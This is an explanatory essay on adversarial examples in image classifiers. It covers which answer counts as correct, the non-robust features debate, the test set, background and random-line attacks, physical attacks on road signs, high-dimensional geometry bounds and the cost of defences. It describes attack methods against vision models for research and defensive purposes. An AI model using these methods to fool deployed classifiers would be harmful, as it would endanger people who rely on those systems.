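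People with no time limit generally identified the altered pictures correctly. The answer that "a human would give" therefore depends on how long the human looks. Elsayed and colleagues are confident that they fooled hurried viewers because viewers with more time could correct them. If an attack also fooled people who looked for as long as they liked, researchers could not detect it from human labels and would need other evidence, such as the word of whoever took the photograph.

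How people label an adversarial image also depends on what they are asked. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), discusses an experiment that gave people a choice of labels for adversarial images and asked which one a computer would most likely assign. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at rates well above chance. But they were predicting the computer's label, so their choices don't show that they would have labelled the images that way themselves.

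### When the right answer changes and the model's doesn't

In the panda example, the model reacts to a change that doesn't matter for the task, and calls the image a gibbon when the right answer is still panda. A model can also make a mistake by ignoring a change that does matter. If somebody alters a handwritten 8 until it is a 3, the model may go on calling it an 8. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) calls such inputs "invariance-based" adversarial examples.

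Both failures can involve the same image. Suppose a model calls an image of a 3 an 8. If there is no limit on the size of a change, an attacker might have produced that image by altering a 3 until the model called it an 8, or by altering an 8 until it became a 3 while the model still called it an 8.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, describes a way to make such images automatically. To alter an 8, the program finds the closest training image of a different digit, perhaps a 3, and shifts it to line up with the 8. It then divides the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and applies some of those clusters to the 8. The aim is to find the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. An attempt succeeds if the human label changes, regardless of any model's output, and the researchers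 can then test the same images on many models.

Distances between handwritten digits show why this is a problem for defences. Goodfellow's lecture compares pictures of digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By ordinary straight-line distance, the closest two pictures of different digits are a 4 and a 9, only 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 readable, but moves it a distance of 4.8. If a developer trains a model to ignore that much noise by giving the same answer for everything within 4.8 of the 4, a model that does so perfectly will also call the 9 a 4.

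Goodfellow uses the comparison to argue for measuring the largest change to any single pixel instead. By that measure the noise has size 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits are 0.76 apart, so a limit between the two can allow the noise without allowing one digit to be changed into the other. But 0.76 is the distance between two existing pictures, and someone who draws a new one may need a smaller change. Tramèr and colleagues report turning one digit into another with changes so small that the models had been trained to ignore them. For some of the models, a correct mathematical proof guaranteed that the answer would not change, but the old answer was wrong because the picture now showed a different digit.

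In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen and colleagues found that classifiers made robust to small perturbations could be more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an input's true class. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) states that no method then available improved resistance to such changes while preserving resistance to ordinary perturbations. Its test data includes 100 examples that people drew by hand with a pixel editor.

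Testers usually score defences against the original picture's label, which can be wrong after the picture is altered. If an 8 has been changed so much that anyone would read it as a 3, the tester will still mark "8" as correct and credit the model with robustness for a wrong answer. This limits how large a change the tester can safely allow.

### Training a model on the "wrong" labels

So far the training data have played little part in deciding what is correct, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave them a larger role. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the perturbation often contains patterns that people can't see but that are associated with the wrong class in real photographs. Many researchers had instead attributed adversarial examples to flaws in the trained network, such as fitting accidental details of its training set.

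They state the idea for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change that the rules allow:

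$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A "non-robust feature" satisfies the first condition but fails the second, so it helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that satisfies the first condition, and does not favour ears and tails over patterns too faint for people to notice.

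The main experiment tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
2. Take each training photograph, choose a target class, and alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the photograph's label with the target class. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

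The new classifier learned a good deal about real cats, though it should have learned nothing useful about them if the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the original classifier. The table shows its accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
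| Altered photographs, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the stronger evidence. Under that scheme, all the dogs might be labelled "cat" and all the cats "bird". Anyone who learned from the visible animals would then call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though everything a person can see in its training pictures was paired with the wrong label.

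Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes count as small and which patterns count as meaningful. On this account, a model that calls the altered panda image a gibbon has relied on a pattern that does help identify gibbons in real photographs. The attacker added that pattern to the image, much as a forger copies a signature, and a bank clerk who accepts a good forgery may also have followed a rule that usually works.

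The altered picture of the panda still has the visible patterns that go with "panda" in the training data, and now also has faint ones that go with "gibbon". The training data supports both labels, so it can't determine which is correct. If the picture is for a photo album that people will search, the developers want "panda", so "gibbon" is a mistake however well the faint patterns predict labels.

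### Replies to the experiment

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reproduced the experiment that used wrong labels. Nobody in the discussion reported a failed replication, and the disagreements were about what the result meant.

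Goh looked for another way the new classifier could have learned. When the target class is random, dogs are no more likely than other animals to carry the label "dog". But altering a picture towards "dog" may also slightly strengthen the visible features of a dog, giving the new classifier a weak but legitimate clue. Goh found that this contributed a little to the result with random targets, but found no evidence that it affected the result with fixed targets, where the visible features remain tied to the wrong label.

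Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new classifier nothing about real photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are "bugs" in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues had rejected as a full explanation. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They claim that fixing bugs won't be enough while models also rely on useful patterns that an attacker can reverse, which is more defensible than the title of their original paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

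Eric Wallace showed that a model can also learn from another model's ordinary errors. In the reply's hypothetical example, a mediocre classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field "frog". A new model trained on such errors learns the same association, and so gets some real frogs right. People can see green backgrounds, so a model can learn from apparently wrong labels without using patterns that are invisible to people. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks likewise saw non-robust features as a special case of a wider problem, models' reliance on superficial correlations.

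Buckner asked whether these useful patterns are real properties of the objects, which human perception misses, or artefacts of how deep learning processes the data. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact that helps to predict where the sun was when someone took a photograph, but it comes from the camera's optics, not the scene. A pattern can therefore be predictive without being a fact about pandas or gibbons. If the patterns are artefacts, a model can follow the regularities in its data perfectly and still detect nothing about the animal. Buckner argues that the field needs a theory of artefacts before anyone can say which patterns are which.

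### Later tests of the claim

Later work suggests that robust and non-robust features are less cleanly divided. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to patterns people recognise. A patch of fur texture, for instance, might mean little by itself but still belong to the visible shape of a cat. The paper also allows for features that respond to artefacts in the dataset and have no link to anything recognisable.

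Ilyas and colleagues had tested the non-robust features with supervised learning, in which every training picture has a label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that these features were much less useful to models trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. This suggests that the features are shortcuts suited to one way of training. The finding doesn't overturn the original accuracy figures, but it weakens the idea that the features are general properties of the photographs.

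Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that there is still no agreed explanation of adversarial examples. They studied the whole range of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. The resulting "cats" looked like noise to people. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and for an undefended network the "cats" varied along about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one class varied along about 10.

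If a network accepts so many images as cats, one of them probably lies very close to any given picture of a dog, so a small change to the dog picture can reach it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better accepted a narrower range, down to about 250 directions for the most robust. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone can't explain this, because robust networks seem to narrow the whole range, not just ignore particular patterns.

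The evidence is mostly a correlation, and the training that makes networks robust may narrow the range as a side effect. It is also compatible with the experiment on wrong labels, since a network could use real patterns and still accept far too many images. But the noise pictures make the choice of standard easier, because no cat was in front of a camera, people don't see one, and no developer wanted the answer "cat".

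### Stickers, a bag and a fallen stop sign

An attacker can also succeed without the model making a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars will crash, which was perhaps the most common motivating story in papers on defences. They point out that this attacker has no reason to keep the changes tiny. She can use stickers or scratches, cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it, or knock it down.

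If an attacker puts stickers on the sign, it is still there and people can still read it. A detector that reports a speed limit is then wrong by human judgement, by the truth about the object and by any sensible specification. If the attacker instead covers the whole sign with a convincing picture of a speed limit sign, a human driver would give the same answer as the detector. That answer matches the visible picture but not the sign underneath. If the attacker puts a bag over the sign, the right answer depends on what the developers specified.

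Once a stop sign is flat on the ground, facing away from the road, a detector that reports no stop sign ahead may be right. The car can still drive into the junction and crash, as the attacker wanted.

Gilmer and colleagues describe this case in two ways. In the caption to their photograph of a fallen sign, they call the attack "100% successful in 'tricking' the ML model". Earlier in the paper, they assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, and cite the same photograph as an example of a goal that someone could reach more easily without one. The earlier description is better because the attacker has changed the road without tricking the detector, whose correct report is no longer enough to keep the passengers safe.

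Knocking a road sign down is also easier and more reliable than altering it subtly. A subtle adversarial sign takes expertise to make, may not work on the system in a particular car, and has to keep working as the light and viewing angle change. Anyone can push a sign over, and a fallen sign has none of these problems. Gilmer and colleagues add that signs already blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack a sign they ought to have. Car makers therefore have to deal with missing signs even without an attacker. A detector that resists tiny perturbations but misses ordinary signs more often would serve them badly, and it wouldn't help when a sign has fallen.

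Whether the fallen sign is an adversarial example depends on what counts as the model. If the model is the sign detector, the attacker caused no mistake, and the 2017 definition doesn't apply unless she meant to cause one. If the model is the whole car, its specification presumably includes crossing junctions safely, so driving straight through is a failure. The car might avoid that failure, without any change to how the detector labels images, by checking a map that records the stop sign or by slowing down wherever it can't tell who has priority.

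### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In San Francisco in 2023, activists protesting against driverless taxis stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, an attack that needed little expertise. The cars typically stayed where they were until somebody took the cone away.

The activists chose an input to disrupt the cars, so their intent is clear. It is less clear that the cars made a mistake. If a car stopped because its sensors registered an object on the bonnet, the sensors were right. The designers probably also intended the car to stop, since driving off with an unexplained object on the bonnet might hurt someone. The taxi did worse than a human driver, who would have got out and removed the cone, but only because it had no way to do the same.

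The attacker at the junction wants a car to keep going when it should stop, and the activists wanted cars to stop even though it was safe to continue, but the model may describe the scene accurately in both cases. If the taxis were reacting to an object they had correctly detected, a more accurate detector would have made the protest work more reliably.

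## Attacks that use ordinary errors

An attacker can also cause a mistake without altering anything. Any classifier with a test error above zero gets some natural inputs wrong, so the attacker can submit ordinary photographs until the model misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack.

They propose the attack as a quick check on research about defences. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since each had some reported test error. They cite eleven papers whose defences increased the test error, and so made the model easier to attack in this way than it would have been with no defence.

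### How many tries it takes

Suppose a model has test error $r$, and the attacker draws each photograph independently from the same source as the test data. The chance that the model gets $n$ photographs in a row right is $(1-r)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one mistake in } n \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-r)^n$$

At a test error of 5%, the chance of finding at least one error is 48.7% after 13 tries and 51.2% after 14. If a defence raises the test error to 13%, the chance passes 50% on the fifth try. The average number of tries needed to find an error is $1/r$, where $r$ is the test error. This is 20 for the undefended model and between 7 and 8 for the defended one.

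How useful ordinary errors are to an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, imagines someone trying to get past a guarded door by wearing glasses with a pattern that fools face recognition. Each failure may lead to arrest, so a low error rate deters the intruder. But if the building uses a commercial system, the intruder can buy a copy and test glasses on it in private.

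His other example is a detector of faked images that is right 99% of the time. A propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts until one gets through, then spread that one widely. That fake may be more credible than it would have been without a detector, because it has passed the test. The propagandist doesn't much care which fake gets through, since many different images would damage the same politician.

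### Sending the same mistake again

The propagandist needs only one success because copies of the image will also get through. Goodfellow had raised this point in his 2018 lecture. Test error is an average over independently drawn examples, but an attacker who has found one input that the model gets wrong can keep submitting it. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, it will be wrong every time.

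In the 2019 article, he works this out for an attacker who can submit $m$ inputs. The attacker spends about $1/r$ of them finding a mistake and the rest repeating it, so the error rate under attack is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With 10,000 inputs and a test error of 2%, the search takes 50 tries on average and the model gets about 99.5% of the inputs wrong. To keep that figure down to 5%, the developers would have to reduce the test error to roughly 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks even the best possible classifier has a higher error rate than that, because some inputs are ambiguous.

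The formula also shows when extra test error matters. An increase in test error from 5% to 13% matters a great deal if an intruder can risk only three or four attempts at the door. It barely matters if an attacker has 10,000 tries, because the error rate under attack rises only from 99.8% to 99.9%.

Goodfellow concludes that lowering the error rate, which Gilmer and colleagues recommend, can't stop this attacker. He calls any fixed model a "sitting duck" and thinks that models will have to keep changing after deployment. Choosing answers at random with fixed probabilities isn't enough, because the attacker can look for an input on which the model is usually wrong and keep sending it. Letting the model decline to answer doesn't solve the problem either, unless it declines on every input it would get wrong.

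Goodfellow describes a deliberately crude defence only to show that a changing model can do better than any fixed one against at least one attack. The model stores every input and refuses to classify any of them a second time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating a mistake, and the error rate can't rise above the ordinary $r$. But a spam filter with this defence would also refuse to classify the second copy of a legitimate e-mail sent to two people. The attacker could add a little noise to each copy, which would force the defender to refuse near-copies too. An attacker with a private copy of the model could collect 10,000 different mistakes beforehand and never need to repeat one.

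These figures assume that the attacker will accept any mistake. If the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, Goodfellow roughly corrects for this by dividing $r$ by the number of classes. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average search grows from 50 tries to 500. In speech recognition, the output is a whole sentence, so there are far more possible outputs, and the test set attack is no longer very effective even without a defence.

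### Hot dogs, backgrounds and lines

Gilmer and colleagues cited Not Hotdog, a popular phone app that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog, as evidence that people without expertise can find errors. The app was reasonably accurate on natural images. They searched Twitter for the app's hashtag and found people who had fooled it with a granola bar, a dachshund in a hot dog costume and a traffic cone.

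The granola bar and the cone are close to pure test set attacks, because they involved little staging. The costumed dachshund is less typical of what the app would have seen in training, though Gilmer and colleagues consider it a similar kind of mistake. The posts show that such errors exist and that anyone with a phone can find them. They don't show how easy the errors are to find, because people post the ones they find and nobody counted the objects that the app got right. Some of the people who posted may also have been surprised users who weren't trying to fool the app.

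Gilmer and colleagues experimented on a model for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained the model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay clearly readable.

The background attack left unchanged every pixel within two steps of a bright pixel, which preserved the digit and a narrow margin around it. It changed the remaining pixels without restriction, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were larger than the distance between some images of different digits, so no model could ignore all changes of that size without confusing some digits.

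The other attack drew lines across the digit at random angles, one at a time, until the model made a mistake. It used no information about the model or its training data, and needed a median of 6 queries. If every line were equally likely to succeed, each would have a chance of between about 11% and 13%, so the attack would work about as well as the test set attack does on a model with that much test error.

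Neither result contradicts Madry and colleagues, who never claimed that their model could withstand larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues expected it to fail. But someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter has no reason to keep the changes below 0.3, and can draw a line across the picture without knowing any machine learning.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

These attacks find errors by trying different inputs. Other research has examined whether a small amount of test error guarantees that there are errors close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data for which the right answer is never in doubt. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one radius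 1.3, and the model has to predict which sphere the point is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The paper then searched for errors by moving random points in small steps that made the network's answer worse. After each step, the point was put back on its sphere so that the right answer could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

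In their later paper on the rules of the game, Gilmer and colleagues describe this as reliably finding errors at a test error below $10^{-8}$. Twenty million tests without an error can't establish a rate that low, since a rate of about 1 in 10 million could plausibly give the same result. The figure better fits a simpler network in the spheres study. Its boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and the network is perfect only if every axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 axes were outside that range, yet its estimated error rate was around $10^{-20}$. The estimate relies on a normal approximation, which can be far off for such rare events, so the exact exponent is unreliable.

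The network can be so accurate even though most of its axes are wrong, because a random point lies partly along all of them and the effects of the wrong axes cancel out. If an attacker moves the point along a few of the worst axes, the effects no longer cancel out.

The paper also proves a bound that holds for every model, however its developers built or trained it. If a model's accuracy on the inner sphere is $p$, and this is at least one half, then the average distance $d$ from a point on that sphere to the nearest error satisfies

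$$d \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is geometric. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, a model would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers even 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

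In 500 dimensions, a test error of 1% limits the average distance to at most about 0.10. Cutting the error by a factor of 100,000, to 1 in 10 million, raises the limit only to about 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks of three different designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the limit. For this dataset, then, the only way to move errors much further away is to have far fewer of them. Adversarial examples are also not a distinct class here, because nearly every error lies close to some correctly classified point.

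The bound does not make errors inevitable. In a separate run, the researchers trained a network of the ellipsoid design on 50 million points instead of one million, and it made no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attacker, after training on a modest amount of data. The method connects points that are closer together than a chosen threshold. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther apart, so a suitable threshold connects all the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated, even after a small perturbation.

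The proof relies on the spheres extending equally in every direction, whereas images of digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used this difference to construct an imaginary set of errors for MNIST that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a test error of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So developers could move errors on digits further away without reducing test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the bound as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

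### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got closer to real images by measuring a different kind of test error. They made many copies of a photograph, each with random noise added, and counted how often the model got them wrong. They then asked how close to the original photograph they should expect to find an error.

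For a linear model, the answer is exact. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the nearest error is at distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this gives a distance of 0.23. Noise at this level changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture and typically moves it a distance of about 5.54. A model that fails on only one in a hundred of these noisy pictures therefore has an error less than a twentieth as far from the original. Random noise rarely moves the picture towards that error, but an attacker can compute a perturbation that does.

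Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test pictures, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples aren't surprisingly close to natural images, given how often the models fail on noisy images.

One of their illustrations is a picture of a panda. Moderate noise made an ImageNet model label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. When they searched for an image that the model would label "miniature poodle", they found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong label, they found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. For this picture, the formula predicted the distance to the "miniature poodle" error quite well, but the "indri" error was at about a tenth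 of the predicted distance.

The paper also contains a proof that applies to any model, linear or not, but covers only the noisy pictures. If the model gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is less than half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The evidence for how close the original, clean photographs are to an error comes from the experiment, which depends on the networks behaving almost linearly near those photographs.

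The defended MNIST model that failed the background attack is an exception. Madry and colleagues had made it more robust to small perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that it did no better in noise. They explain that the model isn't close to linear in the way their argument assumes.

Noise is also only one of many ways a photograph can change. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones. On the most severe change of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model got 55.3% right, compared with 85.7% for the undefended one. An attacker who knew this could lower the contrast. In another test, a model got 57% of very noisy pictures right, but only 10% after the same pictures were compressed. It recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression and labelled it a submarine afterwards, although no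 one had designed the change to fool it.

### Whether the number of errors matters

Gilmer and colleagues argue in the rules paper that a model that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should, intuitively, only be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed, and a footnote points to a subsection that sets out his view.

He writes there that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. Reliability in ordinary use depends on how often errors come up, while security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, whether the attacker can repeat them, and whether many models share them. His example is the sign method that produced the panda. Given a photograph and a value of $\epsilon$, it produces exactly one altered image. The images it can produce have zero volume, but most undefended models get nearly all of them wrong.

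The spheres results support his view better than they support his co-authors' view. An attacker using the test set attack on the first network would need millions of tries on average, probably more than 10 million, so the network is very secure against that attacker. But an attacker who can follow the network's calculations finds an error near almost any starting point. Both attackers face the same number of errors and differ only in how they find them.

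The random-line attack fits the other view better, since it uses no knowledge of the model and works because a large share of the possible lines cause errors. An attacker who can only guess will succeed more often when errors are more common. Gilmer and colleagues go further and advise assuming that any increase in test error makes a system less secure. That advice is too strong if the likely attackers can compute perturbations and the defence stops them.

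### When a defence is worth its cost

Goodfellow's subsection recommends choosing a model for the mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs that it will actually receive. Let $c$ be a model's accuracy on clean inputs and $r$ its accuracy under attack (no longer its test error), with subscripts $u$ for the undefended model and $d$ for the defended one. If a share $p$ of the inputs are attacks, the two models' overall accuracies are

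$$A_u = (1-p)\,c_u + p\,r_u, \qquad A_d = (1-p)\,c_d + p\,r_d$$

The defended model is better when $A_d > A_u$, which means that its gain on attacked inputs outweighs its loss on clean ones:

$$p\,(r_d - r_u) > (1-p)(c_u - c_d)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even share:

$$p = \frac{c_u - c_d}{(c_u - c_d) + (r_d - r_u)}$$

Suppose the defence reduces clean accuracy from 95% to 87% and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 55%. The defence breaks even when attacks make up $8/(8+55)$, or about 12.7%, of inputs. If fewer than one input in eight is an attack, the operator will see fewer mistakes without the defence.

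The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake under attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the gain of 55 points counts as 550 and the break-even share of attacks falls to 1.4%. The result also depends on what the attacker does. If the attacker finds one mistake and repeats it, both models have an accuracy near zero, so the defence has no gain to offset its loss of 8 points and isn't worth having at any share of attacks below 100%.

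Goodfellow's figure of 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) comes from this kind of comparison. ALP trains a model on pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered to fool it, and penalises the model if its scores for the two differ. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that ALP raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 0.7% to 27.9%, while clean accuracy fell slightly to 72%. Given that gain, a break-even share of 7.1% implies a loss of about 2 percentage points in clean accuracy.

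The gain did not hold up in further testing, which showed that ALP had slowed the search for errors without removing them. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models that the ALP team had released. They gave the attacker up to 1,000 steps to improve each picture, while the original tests had allowed at most 10. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and in 98.6% of cases the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

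If we replace 27.9% with 0.6% and keep the loss at 2 points, the break-even share is almost 80%, assuming the undefended model gets nothing right under attack. If that model keeps its reported 0.7%, ALP is never worth using. The ALP team acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from other models, which they hadn't released. Even so, the 7.1% is unreliable. Goodfellow had warned in the lecture that measured accuracies under attack are usually upper bounds, because a better attack may reduce them.

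### The cost of robustness in 2026

Later defences have held up better, but they still reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with undefended ones. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The table gives averages for three RobustBench categories, in which the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column applies the break-even formula to these averages and assumes that an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong.

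| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Break-even share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 35% |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 15% |

Bunzel measured these losses against undefended models of the same design, or of a similar design where he had no figure for the exact one. About half the matches in the whole study are approximate. On CIFAR-100, the loss falls from 17.5 points to 14.0 when only exact matches are counted. The average losses are larger when compared with the best undefended model of any design, at 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. That comparison is less fair to the defences, because it also counts design improvements unrelated to robustness, but it is the relevant one for a company that can deploy any model.

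The trade-off has eased over the years. Only two of the models had higher clean accuracy than their undefended counterparts, by about 0.4 points each. The CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap further.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study classifies 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones correctly. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of clean pictures correctly. If the undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended model is the better choice once attacks make up about 7.3% of inputs. But the defended model is a much easier target for an attacker who submits only natural pictures. Such an attacker has a better than even chance of finding at least one mistake by the 11th picture, compared with the 139th for the undefended model.

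## Definitions that leave intent out

Researchers who prove theorems or rank defences usually want a definition they can apply without knowing who supplied an input or why. Most such definitions concern the points $x'$ within some distance of an input $x$. They differ in the reference answer used to judge the model's answer at $x'$.

### Three ways to compare answers

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for input $x$ and $c(x)$ the correct answer. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions they found in the literature into three groups.

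| Definition | $x'$ counts if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \ne f(x)$ | The model gives a different answer than it gave at the start |
| Error region | $f(x') \ne c(x')$ | The model is wrong about the new point |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \ne c(x)$ | The model's answer isn't the right one for the starting point |

The term "corrupted instance" comes from the idea that the model receives a damaged copy of $x$ and should still recover the label of $x$.

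All three definitions agree on the altered panda. The model classified the original photograph correctly, and the perturbation didn't turn the panda into another animal. Diochnos and colleagues call these conditions initial correctness, $f(x) = c(x)$, and truth proximity, $c(x) = c(x')$. When both hold, $f(x)$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are the same label, so comparing $f(x')$ with any of them gives the same result. When either fails, the definitions can disagree.

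### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the right answer is 1 for inputs of 0 or more and 0 for negative inputs. The model answers 1 only for inputs of 0.2 or more, so it is wrong from 0 up to 0.2. The attacker may move an input by up to 0.3.

| Move | Model's answer, before and after | Right answer, before and after | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
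| 0.3 to 0.15 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.05 to 0.22 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| −0.05 to 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no | yes | no |
| 0.15, no move | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | yes | yes |

The move from 0.3 to 0.15 is like the panda example. In the move from −0.05 to 0.22, the input crosses both thresholds and the model is right at each end, yet the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions count 0.22 as an adversarial example. In the move from −0.05 to 0.1, the right answer changes but the model's answer doesn't, as with the handwritten 8 that became a 3, and only the error region definition counts it. If an input starts at 0.15 and isn't moved, the model makes an ordinary error, which the error region and corrupted instance definitions both count as an adversarial example.

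Diochnos and colleagues define a model's adversarial risk as the chance that a randomly drawn input has at least one such point within reach. If inputs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the risks on the line are as follows.

| Largest move allowed | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
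| 0.3, with the model's threshold corrected to 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

When no move is allowed, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the ordinary error rate of 10%. In the last row, correcting the threshold removes every mistake the model could make, so the error-region risk falls to zero. The other two risks stay at 30% because an input within 0.3 of the threshold can still cross it. They would be 30% for any threshold between −0.3 and 0.3, so at this distance neither gives a developer a reason to prefer the correct one.

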